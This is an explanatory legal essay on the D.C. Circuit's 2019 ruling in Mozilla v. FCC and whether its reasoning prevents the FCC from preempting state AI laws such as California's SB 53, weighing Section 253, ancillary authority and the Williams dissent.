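# Mozilla v. FCC (2019) as a precedent against federal preemption of state AI laws

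## What the court decided in 2019

*Mozilla v. FCC* is a federal appeals court ruling on net neutrality, the principle that internet providers should treat all traffic alike. It bears on AI law because the court held that the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US agency for telephone, radio and cable, could not stop states from regulating a service over which the agency had given up regulatory power. President Trump's Executive Order 14365 of 11 December 2025 directed the FCC and other agencies to act against state AI laws. Analyses of whether the FCC can do so, such as *Can the FCC Preempt State AI Laws* by the president of the Phoenix Center policy institute, soon come to the FCC order in this case and the legal theories behind it.

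### Preemption and the FCC's powers

Preemption is the displacement of state law by federal law. It comes from the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, which makes valid federal law prevail over contrary state law. Linebaugh and Holmes (2021) distinguish three kinds in *Stepping In*, a guide for Congress to the FCC's powers. Express preemption occurs when a federal text names the state laws it displaces, as a statute forbidding states to cap broadband prices would. Field preemption occurs when federal law covers a subject so completely that it leaves no room for state law. If Congress had legislated that thoroughly on broadband, even a harmless state rule would be preempted. Conflict preemption occurs when a particular state law clashes with a federal one. A broadband provider might be unable to obey both laws, as when a state orders it to keep secret the connection speeds that a federal rule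 orders it to publish. Or the provider could obey both, but the state law obstructs what Congress was trying to achieve.

An agency's regulations can displace state law just as a statute can, if the agency acts within the authority Congress gave it. The FCC's authority over a service depends on which part of the Communications Act of 1934 the service falls under. Title II covers telecommunications services, such as telephone calls, which offer the public, for a fee, transmission between points the user picks, with no change to what the user sends. Their providers are common carriers, which must charge just and reasonable rates and may not discriminate unreasonably, though the FCC can forbear from applying particular duties. Title III covers radio, and Title VI covers cable television. Title I contains general provisions and covers information services, which offer a capability for acquiring,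 storing, processing or making available information via telecommunications. Information services are not subject to common-carrier duties, and the FCC has very little direct power over them.

Broadband arguably fits either description. It carries data between customers and the websites they choose, much as a phone line carries a voice. It also includes processing functions, such as the domain name system, which translates a web address into a machine's numerical address, and caching, which keeps copies of popular material close to the customer. The FCC has therefore switched between the two classifications. In 1998 it put broadband over phone lines in Title II. In 2002 it called cable broadband an information service, and in 2005 the Supreme Court upheld that choice in *Brand X* as a permissible reading of an ambiguous statute.

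The classification limited which rules the FCC could impose on broadband providers. In 2014 the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court that hears many challenges to federal agencies, struck down FCC rules against blocking and discrimination. According to Linebaugh and Holmes, the court did so because the rules amounted to common-carrier duties for companies that the FCC had not classified as common carriers. So in 2015 the FCC moved broadband into Title II and banned blocking, throttling (deliberately slowing some traffic) and paid prioritization.

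Besides its direct powers under Titles II, III and VI, the FCC has ancillary authority. This lets it regulate interstate or foreign communication by wire or radio, which Title I covers in general terms, if the regulation is reasonably ancillary to a duty that Congress has given the FCC elsewhere in the Act. The FCC can use this authority to preempt state law. In 1989 the D.C. Circuit let it override state rules on telephone wiring inside buildings because doing so served its Title II authority over interstate telephone service. To preempt state rules on broadband classified under Title I, the FCC would have to identify a comparable duty that its broadband rule helped it perform, such as one concerning telephone or cable service.

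### The 2018 Order and the Preemption Directive

In December 2017 the FCC voted to reverse itself again. Its *Restoring Internet Freedom* (2018) (the "2018 Order") returned broadband to Title I and repealed the 2015 conduct rules. It still required providers to disclose their network practices, performance and commercial terms. To guard against misconduct, the FCC relied on that disclosure, on competition, and on the antitrust and consumer protection laws that other federal agencies enforce.

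In paragraphs 194 to 204 of the order, which the court later named the Preemption Directive, the FCC also tried to preempt state and local measures that would impose rules it had "repealed or decided to refrain from imposing", or "more stringent requirements" for any aspect of broadband that the order addressed. Under the directive, states could not re-enact the federal ban on throttling, regulate rates, require interconnection between networks, or demand disclosures inconsistent with the FCC's own. They kept their general laws on fraud, taxation and commercial dealings, so long as they did not use them in ways that interfered with federal objectives. The FCC said it was worried about a "patchwork" of requirements that could differ in every jurisdiction where a provider did business.

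The FCC relied on two legal theories to preempt state rules. One was the impossibility exception, which lets the agency regulate intrastate matters it cannot separate from interstate ones. The other was what the agency called a longstanding federal policy of nonregulation for information services. The FCC did not claim ancillary authority, which mattered to the court's decision.

### The outcome

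Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, challenged the order together with other internet companies, nonprofits, and state and local governments. On 1 October 2019, a three-judge panel of the D.C. Circuit ruled partly for each side in an unsigned opinion, *Mozilla Corporation v. Federal Communications Commission*.

The court upheld the reclassification of broadband as an information service. It considered itself bound by *Brand X*, and it applied the *Chevron* doctrine, under which courts at that time accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. It vacated the Preemption Directive, which deprived those eleven paragraphs of legal force. And it remanded the order, meaning that it sent it back to the FCC for further work, on three issues:

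- The FCC had failed to examine what its decisions implied for public safety.
- It had not sufficiently explained what reclassification would mean for the regulation of pole attachments, the lines and equipment that companies fix to utility poles.
- It had not adequately addressed the effect on Lifeline, a program that takes $9.25 a month off the bills of low-income subscribers.

The court left the rest of the order in force while the FCC did this work. The judges thought the agency might well be able to fill the gaps, and they did not want to "yet again flick the on-off switch of common-carrier regulation".

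The FCC's problem with Lifeline resembles the one that led the court to vacate the Preemption Directive. When the agency removed broadband from Title II, it freed providers from their duties under that title but also gave up the powers that came with it. Congress had limited the Lifeline subsidy to common carriers. On the face of the statute, broadband became ineligible once it lost that status, and the FCC's lawyers could not explain how the agency could keep paying the subsidy.

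### Why the Preemption Directive fell

The governmental petitioners argued that the directive exceeded the FCC's statutory authority, and the majority agreed. Senior Judge Williams dissented only from this part of the ruling. The majority began with *Louisiana Public Service Commission v. Federal Communications Commission* (1986), a US Supreme Court case about telephone accounting. The FCC had changed how telephone companies write off the cost of their equipment and insisted that states use the same methods when setting rates for calls within their borders, since divergent state methods would frustrate the federal policy of promoting competition. The Supreme Court ruled against the FCC. Section 152(b) of the Communications Act denies the FCC jurisdiction over intrastate communication service, and the Court wrote that an agency "literally has no power to act" until Congress confers power on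 it. The FCC's view of what would best serve federal policy could not substitute for that authority.

The D.C. Circuit then concluded that wherever the FCC has no authority to regulate, "it equally lacks the power to preempt state law". This sentence gives the case its later importance. The court allowed that Congress can also expressly give an agency power to displace state law directly, but Congress had given the FCC no freestanding power of that kind. The directive therefore needed express or ancillary regulatory authority behind it.

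Express authority was the easier question, and the court found that the FCC had none. The FCC had itself removed broadband from Title II. Broadband is not a cable service under Title VI, and the court said it is not a radio transmission under Title III either. The court gave Title III only one sentence, although the FCC had noted in the 2018 Order that Title III's licensing provisions still applied to wireless broadband. But the FCC had not based the directive on Title III.

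The FCC also lacked ancillary authority, for a related reason. Under the D.C. Circuit's earlier decisions, an ancillary rule must serve a duty that comes from Title II, III or VI, and Title I alone is not enough. Because broadband fell outside all three, the FCC had no such duty. The FCC also acknowledged in its brief that the order did not mention ancillary authority.

That left the two theories on which the FCC did rely.

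The impossibility exception comes from a footnote in *Louisiana*. Lower courts had sometimes let the FCC override state rules touching intrastate service, and the justices distinguished those cases from the one before them. They said nobody could separate the interstate and intrastate parts of the matter in the earlier cases, whereas accountants can divide the cost of a telephone exchange between local and long-distance use. Lower courts turned this distinction into a test. The FCC may preempt state regulation if the matter has both interstate and intrastate aspects, if preemption is necessary to protect a valid federal regulatory objective, and if state regulation would negate the FCC's exercise of its lawful authority because the two aspects cannot be "unbundled".

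The FCC argued that broadband clearly fell within the exception, because a single query may fetch data from both inside and outside New York over the same connection, and a provider cannot apply the state's rules to the in-state traffic and federal rules to the rest. The court did not dispute this description of how the internet works. It objected that the exception only helps decide whether a mixed matter belongs to federal or state regulators under the Act. The FCC may regulate a matter on the federal side only to the extent of its statutory authority, because the exception "presupposes the existence of statutory authority to regulate". The *Louisiana* footnote supports this reading. Its example is a pair of cases about customers connecting their own telephones, and the justices noted that the FCC had "acted within its authority" in those cases.

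For more than a decade before Congress overhauled the Act in 1996, the FCC had preempted state regulation of what it then called enhanced services. The FCC argued that Congress had adopted this policy of nonregulation along with the rest of the agency's framework. The D.C. Circuit replied that the power to override state law has to come from Congress and cannot be a by-product of "self-made agency policy". It then examined the statutory provisions that the FCC cited as evidence of Congress's approval.

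Section 230(b)(2) declares it the policy of the United States to preserve a free market for the internet "unfettered by Federal or State regulation". Of everything the FCC cited, this comes closest to addressing state regulation. But it is a statement of policy, and the court had held in Comcast v. FCC (2010) that such statements delegate no regulatory authority. The FCC had itself taken a similar view in the 2018 Order, calling section 230(b) merely hortatory when it explained why it could not impose net neutrality rules.

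The FCC also argued, more indirectly, from section 153(51), which defines a telecommunications carrier and says that such a company "shall be treated as a common carrier" only to the extent that it provides telecommunications services. The FCC read this as barring anyone, including the states, from regulating information services as common carriers. The court saw the provision as a limit on the FCC's power that could not also be a source of it. The judges also found it implausible that Congress would have used a list of fifty-nine definitions to hide an authority to override every state.

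The FCC's best fairness argument relied on section 160(e), which bars states from applying a duty to a Title II service once the FCC has forborne from applying it. The FCC argued that it would be "incongruous" if states had to respect a federal decision to forbear under Title II but could ignore a federal decision that Title II did not apply at all. The court answered that section 160(e) concerns forbearance under Title II, that the FCC had taken broadband out of Title II, and that any complaint about the asymmetry was for Congress. The judges also saw no incongruity, because Congress gave the FCC broad authority over Title II services and, with it, more room to displace state law. Section 253, for instance, provides for preemption of state requirements that prohibit, or have the effect of prohibiting, a telecommunications service. The FCC could have had both light regulation and protection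 from state law by keeping broadband in Title II and forbearing generously, but it could not keep that protection after taking broadband out.

The FCC's most promising precedent was *City of New York v. FCC*, in which a unanimous US Supreme Court sided with the agency in 1988. The FCC had set technical standards for the quality of cable television signals and forbidden cities to impose stricter ones. The justices upheld the ban even though a cable company could have met both sets of standards. They held that a federal regulation can preempt state law without express permission from Congress, and that courts should respect an agency's reasonable choice among conflicting policies that a statute entrusts to it. Both points seem to support the FCC's position on broadband.

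The cases differed because of the Cable Act of 1984. In section 624(e), Congress had authorized the FCC to set the kind of standards at issue, and the justices relied on this before giving weight to the FCC's ten-year practice of preemption. They also repeated the statement in *Louisiana* that an agency has no power until Congress confers it. On the D.C. Circuit's reading, the two precedents are consistent because an agency can often preempt without a specific instruction if it has power to regulate the subject, but not otherwise. It would therefore be a mistake to cite *Mozilla* for the idea that agencies always need an express preemption clause, since the court required one only where the agency lacked regulatory authority.

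The majority added that the Act envisages a role for states in broadband, citing provisions that encourage state broadband initiatives and refer to state commissions with regulatory jurisdiction. These provisions support the majority's conclusion, but its argument that the FCC lacked authority to preempt would stand without them.

### What the court left open

The FCC also argued that even if it lacked authority for the Preemption Directive, the court should leave the directive in place because ordinary conflict preemption would produce the same result. The court rejected this argument partly because the FCC's lawyers confirmed at oral argument that the directive was broader than conflict preemption. In addition, whether a state law conflicts with federal law depends on what that law requires and how it operates, and no state law was before the judges. They could not find that every possible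 state broadband rule would obstruct the 2018 Order.

The court expressly declined to consider what preemptive effect the surviving parts of the 2018 Order might have, whether under conflict preemption or any other implied doctrine. If the FCC can explain how a state practice "actually undermines" the order, it can invoke conflict preemption against that practice. The FCC therefore lost the power to preempt state laws broadly in advance, but it can still argue for preemption one state law at a time. Arnold & Porter's *FCC Internet Deregulation Survives Court Challenge* (2019) predicted that conflict preemption would be central to the pending suits over net neutrality laws in California and Vermont.

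How much this opening matters depends on what a state law could conflict with. The FCC's disclosure rule survived, so a state law that contradicted it could plausibly be preempted. A state ban on throttling would be harder to preempt because the FCC repealed the federal ban without replacing it, which left no federal command for the state ban to contradict. To find the ban an obstacle to federal policy, a court would have to treat the FCC's decision to leave providers alone as binding on the states, and the agency had just failed to show that it had authority to bind them expressly. The majority did not settle this question. It distinguished the FCC's authority to preempt state law expressly from the preemption that might be implied by choices within the agency's power, and choosing Title I was within its power. Later appeals court rulings addressed the question further.

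Apart from the question it left open, most of what the court wrote about preemption concerns the source of the FCC's power and does not depend on how broad the directive was. The Harvard Law Review's *Administrative Law Recent Case* focuses on the open question, treating the decision as a ruling on timing and breadth: the FCC could not block all states at once, but its order may yet stop individual states from enacting stricter laws. That is right about what remains possible, but it gives too little weight to the rest of the court's reasoning.

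### The holding and the broader principle

The court held that the FCC had no statutory authority to issue a categorical ban on state broadband regulation once it had classified broadband as an information service under Title I. Later readers draw a much broader principle from the case, that an agency with no power to regulate something has no power to stop states from regulating it. This fairly describes the court's reasoning, at least for the FCC, and Linebaugh and Holmes also present it as the general rule that courts apply to the agency. The principle is easy to extend to other agencies and technologies because it comes from *Louisiana*, where the justices referred to federal agencies in general.

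Some of the support for the *Mozilla* holding is harder to apply in other settings. In both *Mozilla* and *Louisiana*, the FCC lacked a grant of power, and section 152(b) also expressly denied it power over intrastate service. The Supreme Court wrote in *Louisiana* in 1986 that it might have been inclined to accept a broad reading of the FCC's general mandate if that section had not existed. Where there is no such provision, an opponent of preemption can rely only on the lack of a grant. That should usually be enough, since the Supreme Court has written that agencies need power from Congress before they can act, but it is a weaker argument than the one before the D.C. Circuit.

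The ruling also addresses only the arguments the FCC made, because courts review an agency's order on the grounds the agency gave for it. The FCC gave two grounds, and in neither did it claim regulatory authority over broadband. *Mozilla* therefore did not decide whether an agency could preempt a state law if it had real authority over the law's subject, from any part of its statute. The decision does not limit Congress, which can preempt state law by statute or give an agency the power to do so, whether or not federal regulation replaces the state law.

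## The case that the ruling bars the FCC from overriding state AI laws

### What opponents were answering

The White House's AI Action Plan, published in July 2025, recommended that the FCC evaluate whether state AI regulations interfere with the agency's duties and powers under the Communications Act. The FCC had never claimed any authority over AI. In *Can the FCC Preempt State Laws on AI?*, published that September, Harold Feld of Public Knowledge, an open-internet advocacy group, suggested that the White House chose the FCC because no other federal agency had both preemption power and even vaguely relevant jurisdiction.

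FCC Chairman Brendan Carr said at an industry conference in September that the Communications Act lets the FCC preempt state and local rules that effectively prohibit telecom services, Route Fifty reported in *FCC chair floats preempting state AI laws* (2025). He cited Section 253 and Section 332, which concerns mobile services, and said states might be regulating some AI services too heavily.

On 30 September the FCC issued a Notice of Inquiry, a request for information that comes before any proposed rule. Most of it is about permits, fees and delays for companies that want to run cables along public roads. In its one sentence on AI, in paragraph 53, the FCC (2025) asked whether it should consider whether state or local laws "seeking to govern or limit uses of AI" effectively prohibit wireline telecommunications services. It did not define AI or name a state AI law. But in paragraph 56 it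 maintained that it may declare a whole category of state laws inconsistent with Section 253, so the inquiry could lead to a ruling nearly as sweeping as the Preemption Directive.

In a companion notice on wireless networks, the FCC asked commenters to "provide legal theories" for its authority to preempt state AI regulations. Commissioner Anna Gomez called that authority "dubious at best", according to Regulatory Oversight, a site that follows state attorneys general.

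President Trump gave the FCC a different task in Executive Order 14365. Section 6 directs it to open a proceeding on whether to create a national reporting and disclosure standard for AI models, which would displace conflicting state laws. The deadline was 90 days after the Commerce Department published an evaluation of state AI laws (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025). The order does not itself preempt any state laws. *Legal Obstacles to Implementation of the AI Executive Order* (Bullock, 2025), written for the legal research group LawAI, points out that it is also unclear what statute would let the FCC issue such a standard. In its notice, the FCC had asked only whether state AI laws obstruct telecommunications, while the standard would have it regulate AI developers directly, which is a much larger claim of power.

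### Why the FCC would lack authority

Opponents of preemption rely on the *Mozilla* majority's conclusion that the FCC cannot preempt state law where it has no power to regulate. Congress gave the FCC power over telecommunications, radio and cable television. They argue that AI is none of these, so the FCC cannot regulate it and therefore cannot stop states from doing so.

This argument does not depend on the merits of state AI laws, and some opponents of those laws accept it. Dunstan, Szóka and Jung (2025), of the think tank TechFreedom, called preemption necessary in *Comments of TechFreedom* but said it must come from Congress. Spiwak, the Phoenix Center's president, takes the same view. In *Can the Federal Communications Commission Preempt State AI Laws?*, he reviewed the case law and put the chance that the Communications Act preempts state AI laws at "slim to none".

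The claim that AI is not telecommunications rests on the statutory definition, which covers only transmission that leaves the user's information unchanged. A chatbot composes something new in reply to what the user sends. An AI system can also run entirely inside a data center, without transmitting anything over a public network. Dunstan and colleagues argue that using a network gives the FCC no more power over an AI system than trucking produce on highways gives the Department of Transportation over farming. They compare AI companies with Netflix because both are edge providers, companies that offer content or applications over the internet. The FCC declined to regulate edge providers even in 2015, when it put broadband under Title II.

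Feld of Public Knowledge goes further and suggests that AI, which he first describes as the quintessential information service, may no longer be one. An information service, by definition, works "via telecommunications". In January 2025 the Sixth Circuit, another federal appeals court, held that broadband is itself an information service, and the FCC treats information services and telecommunications as mutually exclusive. On Feld's reading, an AI service that reaches its users over broadband therefore no longer reaches them via telecommunications.

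Feld's extra step is clever but probably wrong. The Act defines telecommunications as transmission and a telecommunications service as the offer of transmission to the public for a fee, so broadband can involve telecommunications without being a telecommunications service. The Sixth Circuit also wrote, in the same decision, that everyone agrees edge providers offer an information service. But opponents of preemption do not need this step, because the FCC has no direct power over AI under either description.

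That leaves ancillary authority. To use it, the FCC needs general jurisdiction over the matter, as communication by wire or radio, and a related duty elsewhere in the Act. Feld relies on *American Library Association v. FCC* (2005), in which the D.C. Circuit struck down an FCC rule requiring manufacturers to build copy protection into devices that receive digital television broadcasts. The court described the rule as "ancillary to nothing" and held that the agency's general jurisdiction did not extend to what happens before or after the transmission itself.

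The precedent makes AI a harder case for the FCC than broadband was. Broadband is plainly communication by wire, so in *Mozilla* the FCC lacked only a related statutory duty. Much of what states regulate in AI, such as how a company tests a model or decides whom to hire with it, happens before or after any transmission, so the FCC would lack general jurisdiction as well as a related duty. *American Library Association* is less decisive for a chatbot's answer while it is being transmitted to the user, but the FCC would still need a related duty under Title II, III or VI.

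Feld cites a second D.C. Circuit case to show how closely a rule must relate to the statutory duty behind it. In *MPAA v. FCC*, the court held that the FCC could not require television companies to provide video description for blind viewers, even though Congress had told it to act on closed captioning for deaf viewers and the FCC has broad power over broadcasting. By that standard, a duty concerning telephone service is unlikely to support a rule on AI safety reports.

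### The power the FCC gave away

Public Knowledge argues that the FCC's earlier deregulation of broadband is now an obstacle to preempting the states, a problem Feld says he has been warning the agency about since 2010. During the first Trump administration, the FCC under Chairman Ajit Pai gave up its authority over broadband in the 2018 Order, and with it the power to stop states from regulating broadband themselves. Under the second Trump administration, the FCC is seeking the power to preempt state regulation of services that run on broadband.

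The FCC can no longer solve this by reclassifying broadband. It returned broadband to Title II in 2024, but the Sixth Circuit set that decision aside and settled the classification as a matter of law. Pai's FCC also gave up a possible alternative in Section 1302, formerly Section 706, which tells the FCC to encourage the deployment of advanced telecommunications. An earlier FCC had read that section as a grant of regulatory power, but the 2018 Order reinterpreted it as a mere statement of policy. Carr could reverse that reading, but he would have to persuade a court that no longer defers to the agency's interpretation. Feld also sees no connection between broadband deployment and AI, and Spiwak adds that Section 1302 contains no clear statement that Congress meant it to preempt state law.

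Dunstan and colleagues think Public Knowledge puts too much weight on broadband's classification, since in their view AI could never be a telecommunications service, however broadband is classified. They are right that an AI developer would remain outside Title II even if its customers' internet connections were covered by it. Feld does not really disagree, since he describes AI as "one step further removed" from telecommunications than broadband.

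The classification matters more for the narrower theory in the FCC's notice. If broadband were a telecommunications service, Section 253 would protect it directly, and the FCC could ask whether a state AI law was keeping companies from offering broadband. Because it isn't, the FCC has to find a telephone or other telecommunications service that the law obstructs. This helps explain why the FCC also asked about "commingled" facilities, which carry telecommunications and other services over the same lines.

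### The filings at the FCC

On 17 December 2025, a bipartisan group of 23 attorneys general answered the wireline notice, responding in particular to the US Chamber of Commerce and other groups that had supported preemption (States of Arizona et al., *Reply Comments of the States of Arizona, California, Colorado, Connecticut, Delaware*, 2025). The attorneys general call AI "a classic information service" and quote *Mozilla*'s sentence that the FCC cannot preempt where it lacks the authority to regulate. They do not discuss the facts of the case or how AI differs from broadband.

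The case against FCC preemption also draws on two arguments that the *Mozilla* majority did not need. Under *Gregory v. Ashcroft*, a 1991 Supreme Court decision, Congress must be "unmistakably clear" if it means to upset the usual balance between federal and state power. Under the major questions doctrine, courts expect clear authorization from Congress before an agency decides a matter of great political or economic importance. Section 152(b), which supported the states in *Louisiana* and *Mozilla*, protects only their power over intrastate communication service. A state law on AI development does not regulate a communication service, so its defenders need another reason to read the FCC's powers narrowly. The major questions doctrine is probably the better argument, because *Gregory* concerned a state's retirement rules for its own judges and a court might not extend it to ordinary business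 regulation.

The attorneys general also warn that an FCC with power over everything that uses AI could stop a state court from disciplining a lawyer who filed a brief full of invented citations. That overstates the proposal, since the FCC asked only about laws that effectively prohibit telecommunications services. Their list of actual state laws is more persuasive. It includes rules on deepfakes, using AI to set rents, and telling consumers when they are dealing with an AI, none of which seems likely to keep a company from offering telephone service.

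Their remaining objection is procedural. The FCC did not define AI, identify any state law or describe any effect on telecommunications, so they say the public had no fair chance to comment. The FCC could fix this by issuing a more specific notice, but if it lacks authority, only Congress could grant it.

The filing is weakest on AI that telephone companies use to run their networks. INCOMPAS, a telecommunications trade association, had asked the FCC to consider state restrictions on AI tools for call routing and fraud detection. States of Arizona et al. reply that using software is not the same as providing a telecommunications service. That is true of a customer service chatbot, but a state that restricted automated call routing would be regulating how a company delivers telephone calls, and the FCC has authority over telephone service. *Mozilla* would not by itself protect such a law.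 Dunstan and colleagues avoid this problem by limiting their argument to state AI laws that do not directly affect communications networks.

Nineteen attorneys general, 18 of whom had joined the first filing, made the same case against the wireless notice and cited *Mozilla* in the same words in States of California et al.'s *Reply Comments of the States of California, Colorado, Connecticut, Delaware, Hawai’i, Illinois* (2026). They described the FCC's request for legal theories as an attempt to "crowdsource legal authority" and took it as evidence that Congress had provided none.

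The advocacy groups Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), Surveillance Technology Oversight Project (STOP) and Free Press filed reply comments on the wireline notice on 18 December. According to EPIC's summary of the filing (EPIC 2026), the groups argued that Congress never gave the FCC jurisdiction to preempt state AI regulations. They also argued that preemption would be unwise and unpopular, citing the amount of state legislation on AI and the persistent opposition to preemption bills in Congress. The summary does not mention *Mozilla*.

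Most of the other opponents rely on the principle in *Mozilla* without naming the case. Feld recounts the failure of the 2018 preemption attempt and says every court that has considered the question has required actual regulatory authority. Bullock states the general rule that an agency needs authority from Congress, and cites Feld and Spiwak for its application to the FCC. Dunstan and colleagues build their argument on *Louisiana* and *American Library Association*. Blair Levin, an analyst at the research firm New Street, told investors in August 2025 that case law suggests the FCC cannot preempt where it cannot regulate, according to Communications Daily's *FCC Could Likely Do Little to Curb State Regulation of AI* (2025). Spiwak, by contrast, analyzes *Mozilla* at length.

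Opponents of preemption lose little by not citing *Mozilla* by name, because *Louisiana* is a Supreme Court decision that binds every federal court, while *Mozilla* binds only courts within the D.C. Circuit. *Mozilla* is useful mainly because its facts are closer to a dispute over state AI laws. The FCC was trying to override state laws on an internet service that it did not itself regulate.

### SB 53 under the *Mozilla* test

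The reasoning would apply, for example, if the FCC adopted a federal disclosure standard for AI models and declared that it displaced California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 the day before the FCC issued its notices. The law covers developers of frontier models, the most advanced AI systems. Bullock describes it as a light-touch transparency law that requires these developers to create safety protocols of a kind they already write and publish. A leaked draft of Executive Order 14365 criticized SB 53 by name. The final version does not, though Bullock still thought the law was a probable target.

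A court following *Mozilla* would first ask whether the FCC has express authority over the conduct that the state law regulates. Writing a safety protocol is not a telecommunications service under Title II, a radio transmission under Title III or a cable service under Title VI. The court would also ask whether Congress had given the FCC power to preempt state law directly. Section 253 allows preemption, but only to protect telecommunications services. California's SB 53 requires AI developers to document and disclose certain information, and does not stop telephone companies from offering service.

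Ancillary authority would fail for the reasons Feld gives. A developer writes its protocol before any user sends a message, so writing it is not part of the transmission that the FCC's general jurisdiction covers. Even if a court read that jurisdiction more broadly, the FCC would have to name a duty under Title II, III or VI that its AI standard helped it perform, and no commenter has identified a convincing one.

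The impossibility exception would not save the FCC's case, because it applies only when an agency already has authority over the subject. The FCC would have a stronger argument on the facts. A developer generally offers the same model across the country and cannot sensibly write a safety protocol for its California users alone, so in practice SB 53 affects how it behaves everywhere. This is the strongest practical complaint about state AI laws. It resembles the FCC's complaint about inseparable broadband traffic in *Mozilla*, which failed for the same lack of authority.

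Appealing to federal policy would not help the FCC. In the executive order, President Trump declared a policy of sustaining American dominance in AI through a "minimally burdensome" national framework, but that policy, like the FCC's own policy of nonregulation in *Mozilla*, is not an act of Congress. Section 230(b)(2) would not help either, because the court has already treated it as a statement of policy that delegates no power.

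The FCC's last resort would be conflict preemption, which the majority left open. SB 53 currently has little to conflict with, because the disclosure rule that survived from the 2018 Order applies to broadband providers, and an AI developer can obey SB 53 without affecting it. A new federal standard could create a conflict, for instance if it required developers to keep confidential a safety protocol that California required them to publish. A valid federal rule would then prevail. But California would argue that the rule was invalid, and the court would have to decide whether Congress had given the FCC any power over AI developers before letting the rule displace SB 53.

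## The case for federal preemption, and the replies to it

### Section 253

The D.C. Circuit struck down the Preemption Directive because Congress had given the FCC no power to issue it. Supporters of federal preemption start with Section 253 of the Communications Act, which does give the FCC a power to preempt. The section forbids any state or local requirement that "may prohibit or have the effect of prohibiting" a company's ability to offer a telecommunications service. When the FCC finds a violation, it "shall preempt the enforcement" of the law "to the extent necessary to correct" the problem. According to Spiwak, the FCC has successfully used this power against state laws that deterred private companies from building telecommunications networks.

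An order under Section 253 would avoid most of the problems the FCC faced in *Mozilla*. The agency would not have to infer a power to preempt from a power to regulate, because the D.C. Circuit majority cited the section as an express authorization to preempt. States would also have a harder time invoking section 152(b), because Section 253 covers intrastate as well as interstate service. A court would therefore have to decide how far the section reaches, a question more favorable to the FCC than whether it has any power to preempt.

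FCC Chairman Brendan Carr reads the section broadly. He told a Politico event on 16 September 2025 that the FCC can step in when a state or local law prohibits the deployment of "modern infrastructure", and that the agency would look for AI laws that "inhibit infrastructure build investment", according to the trade news site Broadband Breakfast (*Trump AI Plan Spurs FCC Review of State Regulations*, 2025). Carr did not explain how an AI law would do that. His reasoning is presumably that AI creates demand for network capacity, so a state that discourages AI also discourages companies from building networks.

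The reply is that Section 253 protects telecommunications services, which are not the same as "modern infrastructure" or investment. A data center is modern infrastructure, but it need not offer telecommunications. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025) tried to narrow this gap by asking the FCC to reaffirm that the section protects infrastructure capable of carrying telecommunications and other services together. That makes sense for construction permits, since a city that blocks a fiber line also blocks the telephone calls it would have carried. It supports Carr's argument much less, because a typical AI law blocks neither the line nor the calls.

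If lost investment were enough to justify preemption, the FCC could also preempt state taxes and wage laws. The attorneys general who oppose preemption made a similar point in their filing, which Broadband Breakfast's *State Attorneys General to FCC* (2026) quotes. They wrote that the FCC had never suggested that Section 253 let it override state oversight of "decisions made by software", and could not plausibly do so unless it was ready to regulate the entire economy.

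The Supreme Court has already declined to give Section 253 its broadest possible meaning. In *Nixon v. Missouri Municipal League* (2004), cities that wanted to sell telecommunications services argued that they were "any entity" and that Section 253 therefore protected them from a state ban. The Court disagreed and set aside their claims about the benefits of municipal service. The decision rested on a state's control over its own subdivisions, so it does not settle what the section means for private companies. But it weakens arguments for a broad reading that rely mainly on the value of AI. Section 253(b) also preserves certain state requirements that protect public safety and consumers, so even an AI law that did impede telephone service might survive.

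The FCC has a stronger case for preempting state laws about how carriers themselves use AI. According to *FCC seeks to remove barriers to network deployment*, a summary of the two notices by the law firm Hogan Lovells, the FCC is asking about rules that limit the use of AI in developing and deploying networks. Suppose a state required a human operator to approve every routing decision in a telephone network. A modern carrier probably could not offer service on those terms, so the FCC could preempt the requirement. If the rule only made service more expensive, preemption would be harder to justify. The trade association INCOMPAS, in *Comments on Wireline Deployment NOI* (2025), asked the FCC to remove barriers "materially inhibiting" deployment, which is an easier test to meet than prohibition, though the barriers it listed were delays, fees and permit conditions.

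California's SB 53, by contrast, does not affect telephone service. If a state put both kinds of rule in one statute, the FCC could preempt the routing rule but not the rest, because Section 253 allows preemption only to the extent necessary.

Carr has also cited section 332, which covers mobile services, but it gives weaker support for preemption. Spiwak points out that in section 332(c)(3) Congress itself barred states from regulating mobile carriers' entry and rates. The FCC judges petitions from states that want an exception, and the states keep control of "other terms and conditions". The FCC's wireless notice instead named section 332(c)(7), according to the law firm HWG's *AI & Emerging Technologies Alert* (2025). That paragraph concerns local decisions about where antennas and towers may go, and few AI laws involve such decisions.

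### The Williams dissent

Senior Judge Williams, who dissented from the preemption ruling in *Mozilla*, thought the majority misunderstood the purpose of preemption. He accepted that an agency needs authority from Congress and that the FCC had no express authority to preempt, but he argued that courts can infer such authority and should do so here. Congress had let the FCC choose between Title II and Title I for broadband, and all three judges agreed that it could choose Title I. The challengers did not contest in court the FCC's finding that providers cannot treat in-state traffic separately. A provider that must follow California's net neutrality rules for some of its traffic will therefore follow them for all of it, so on the majority's view, Williams wrote, "the most draconian state policy trumps all else".

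Williams saw no reason why a decision to regulate lightly should get less protection than a decision to regulate heavily. If an agency thinks an industry works best under market competition, strict state rules defeat its purpose, just as they would if they undermined a federal mandate. He noted that Congress acted on the same idea when it barred states from regulating airline prices and routes so that they could not undo airline deregulation. He also quoted the Supreme Court's remark in *Arkansas Electric* (1983) that a federal decision to forgo regulation can have "as much pre-emptive force as a decision to regulate".

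The majority denied that its view favored heavy regulation. If the FCC had kept broadband in Title II, it could have used forbearance to regulate as lightly or as heavily as it liked, and states would have had to respect its choice. The Supreme Court had found no preemption in *Arkansas Electric*. Williams's other main Supreme Court example, *Ray v. Atlantic Richfield* (1978), involved limits on the size of oil tankers, which the federal official did have power to set.

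Williams thought the Title II option was largely illusory. Before forbearing from a duty, the FCC must find that enforcing it is unnecessary to keep rates reasonable or protect customers. Williams doubted that the agency could put broadband in Title II because the market was failing and then find that none of the Title II duties were needed, which he called "a neat trick". He was probably right that the FCC could not forbear from so much that broadband would be regulated as lightly as under Title I. But it could forbear from a good part of Title II, and Williams acknowledged that it had forborne from "a slew" of its Title II powers in 2015.

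Williams was more persuasive about conflict preemption, which the majority had left available to the FCC. If choosing Title I leaves only what he called "federal white space", a state net neutrality law has nothing to conflict with. The majority never gave an example of a state law that would conflict. The only possible conflict Williams could see was with the disclosure rules for broadband providers, which the FCC had issued under section 257. Still, this shows only that the majority offered the FCC less than it seemed to, not that Congress gave the FCC the power it claimed.

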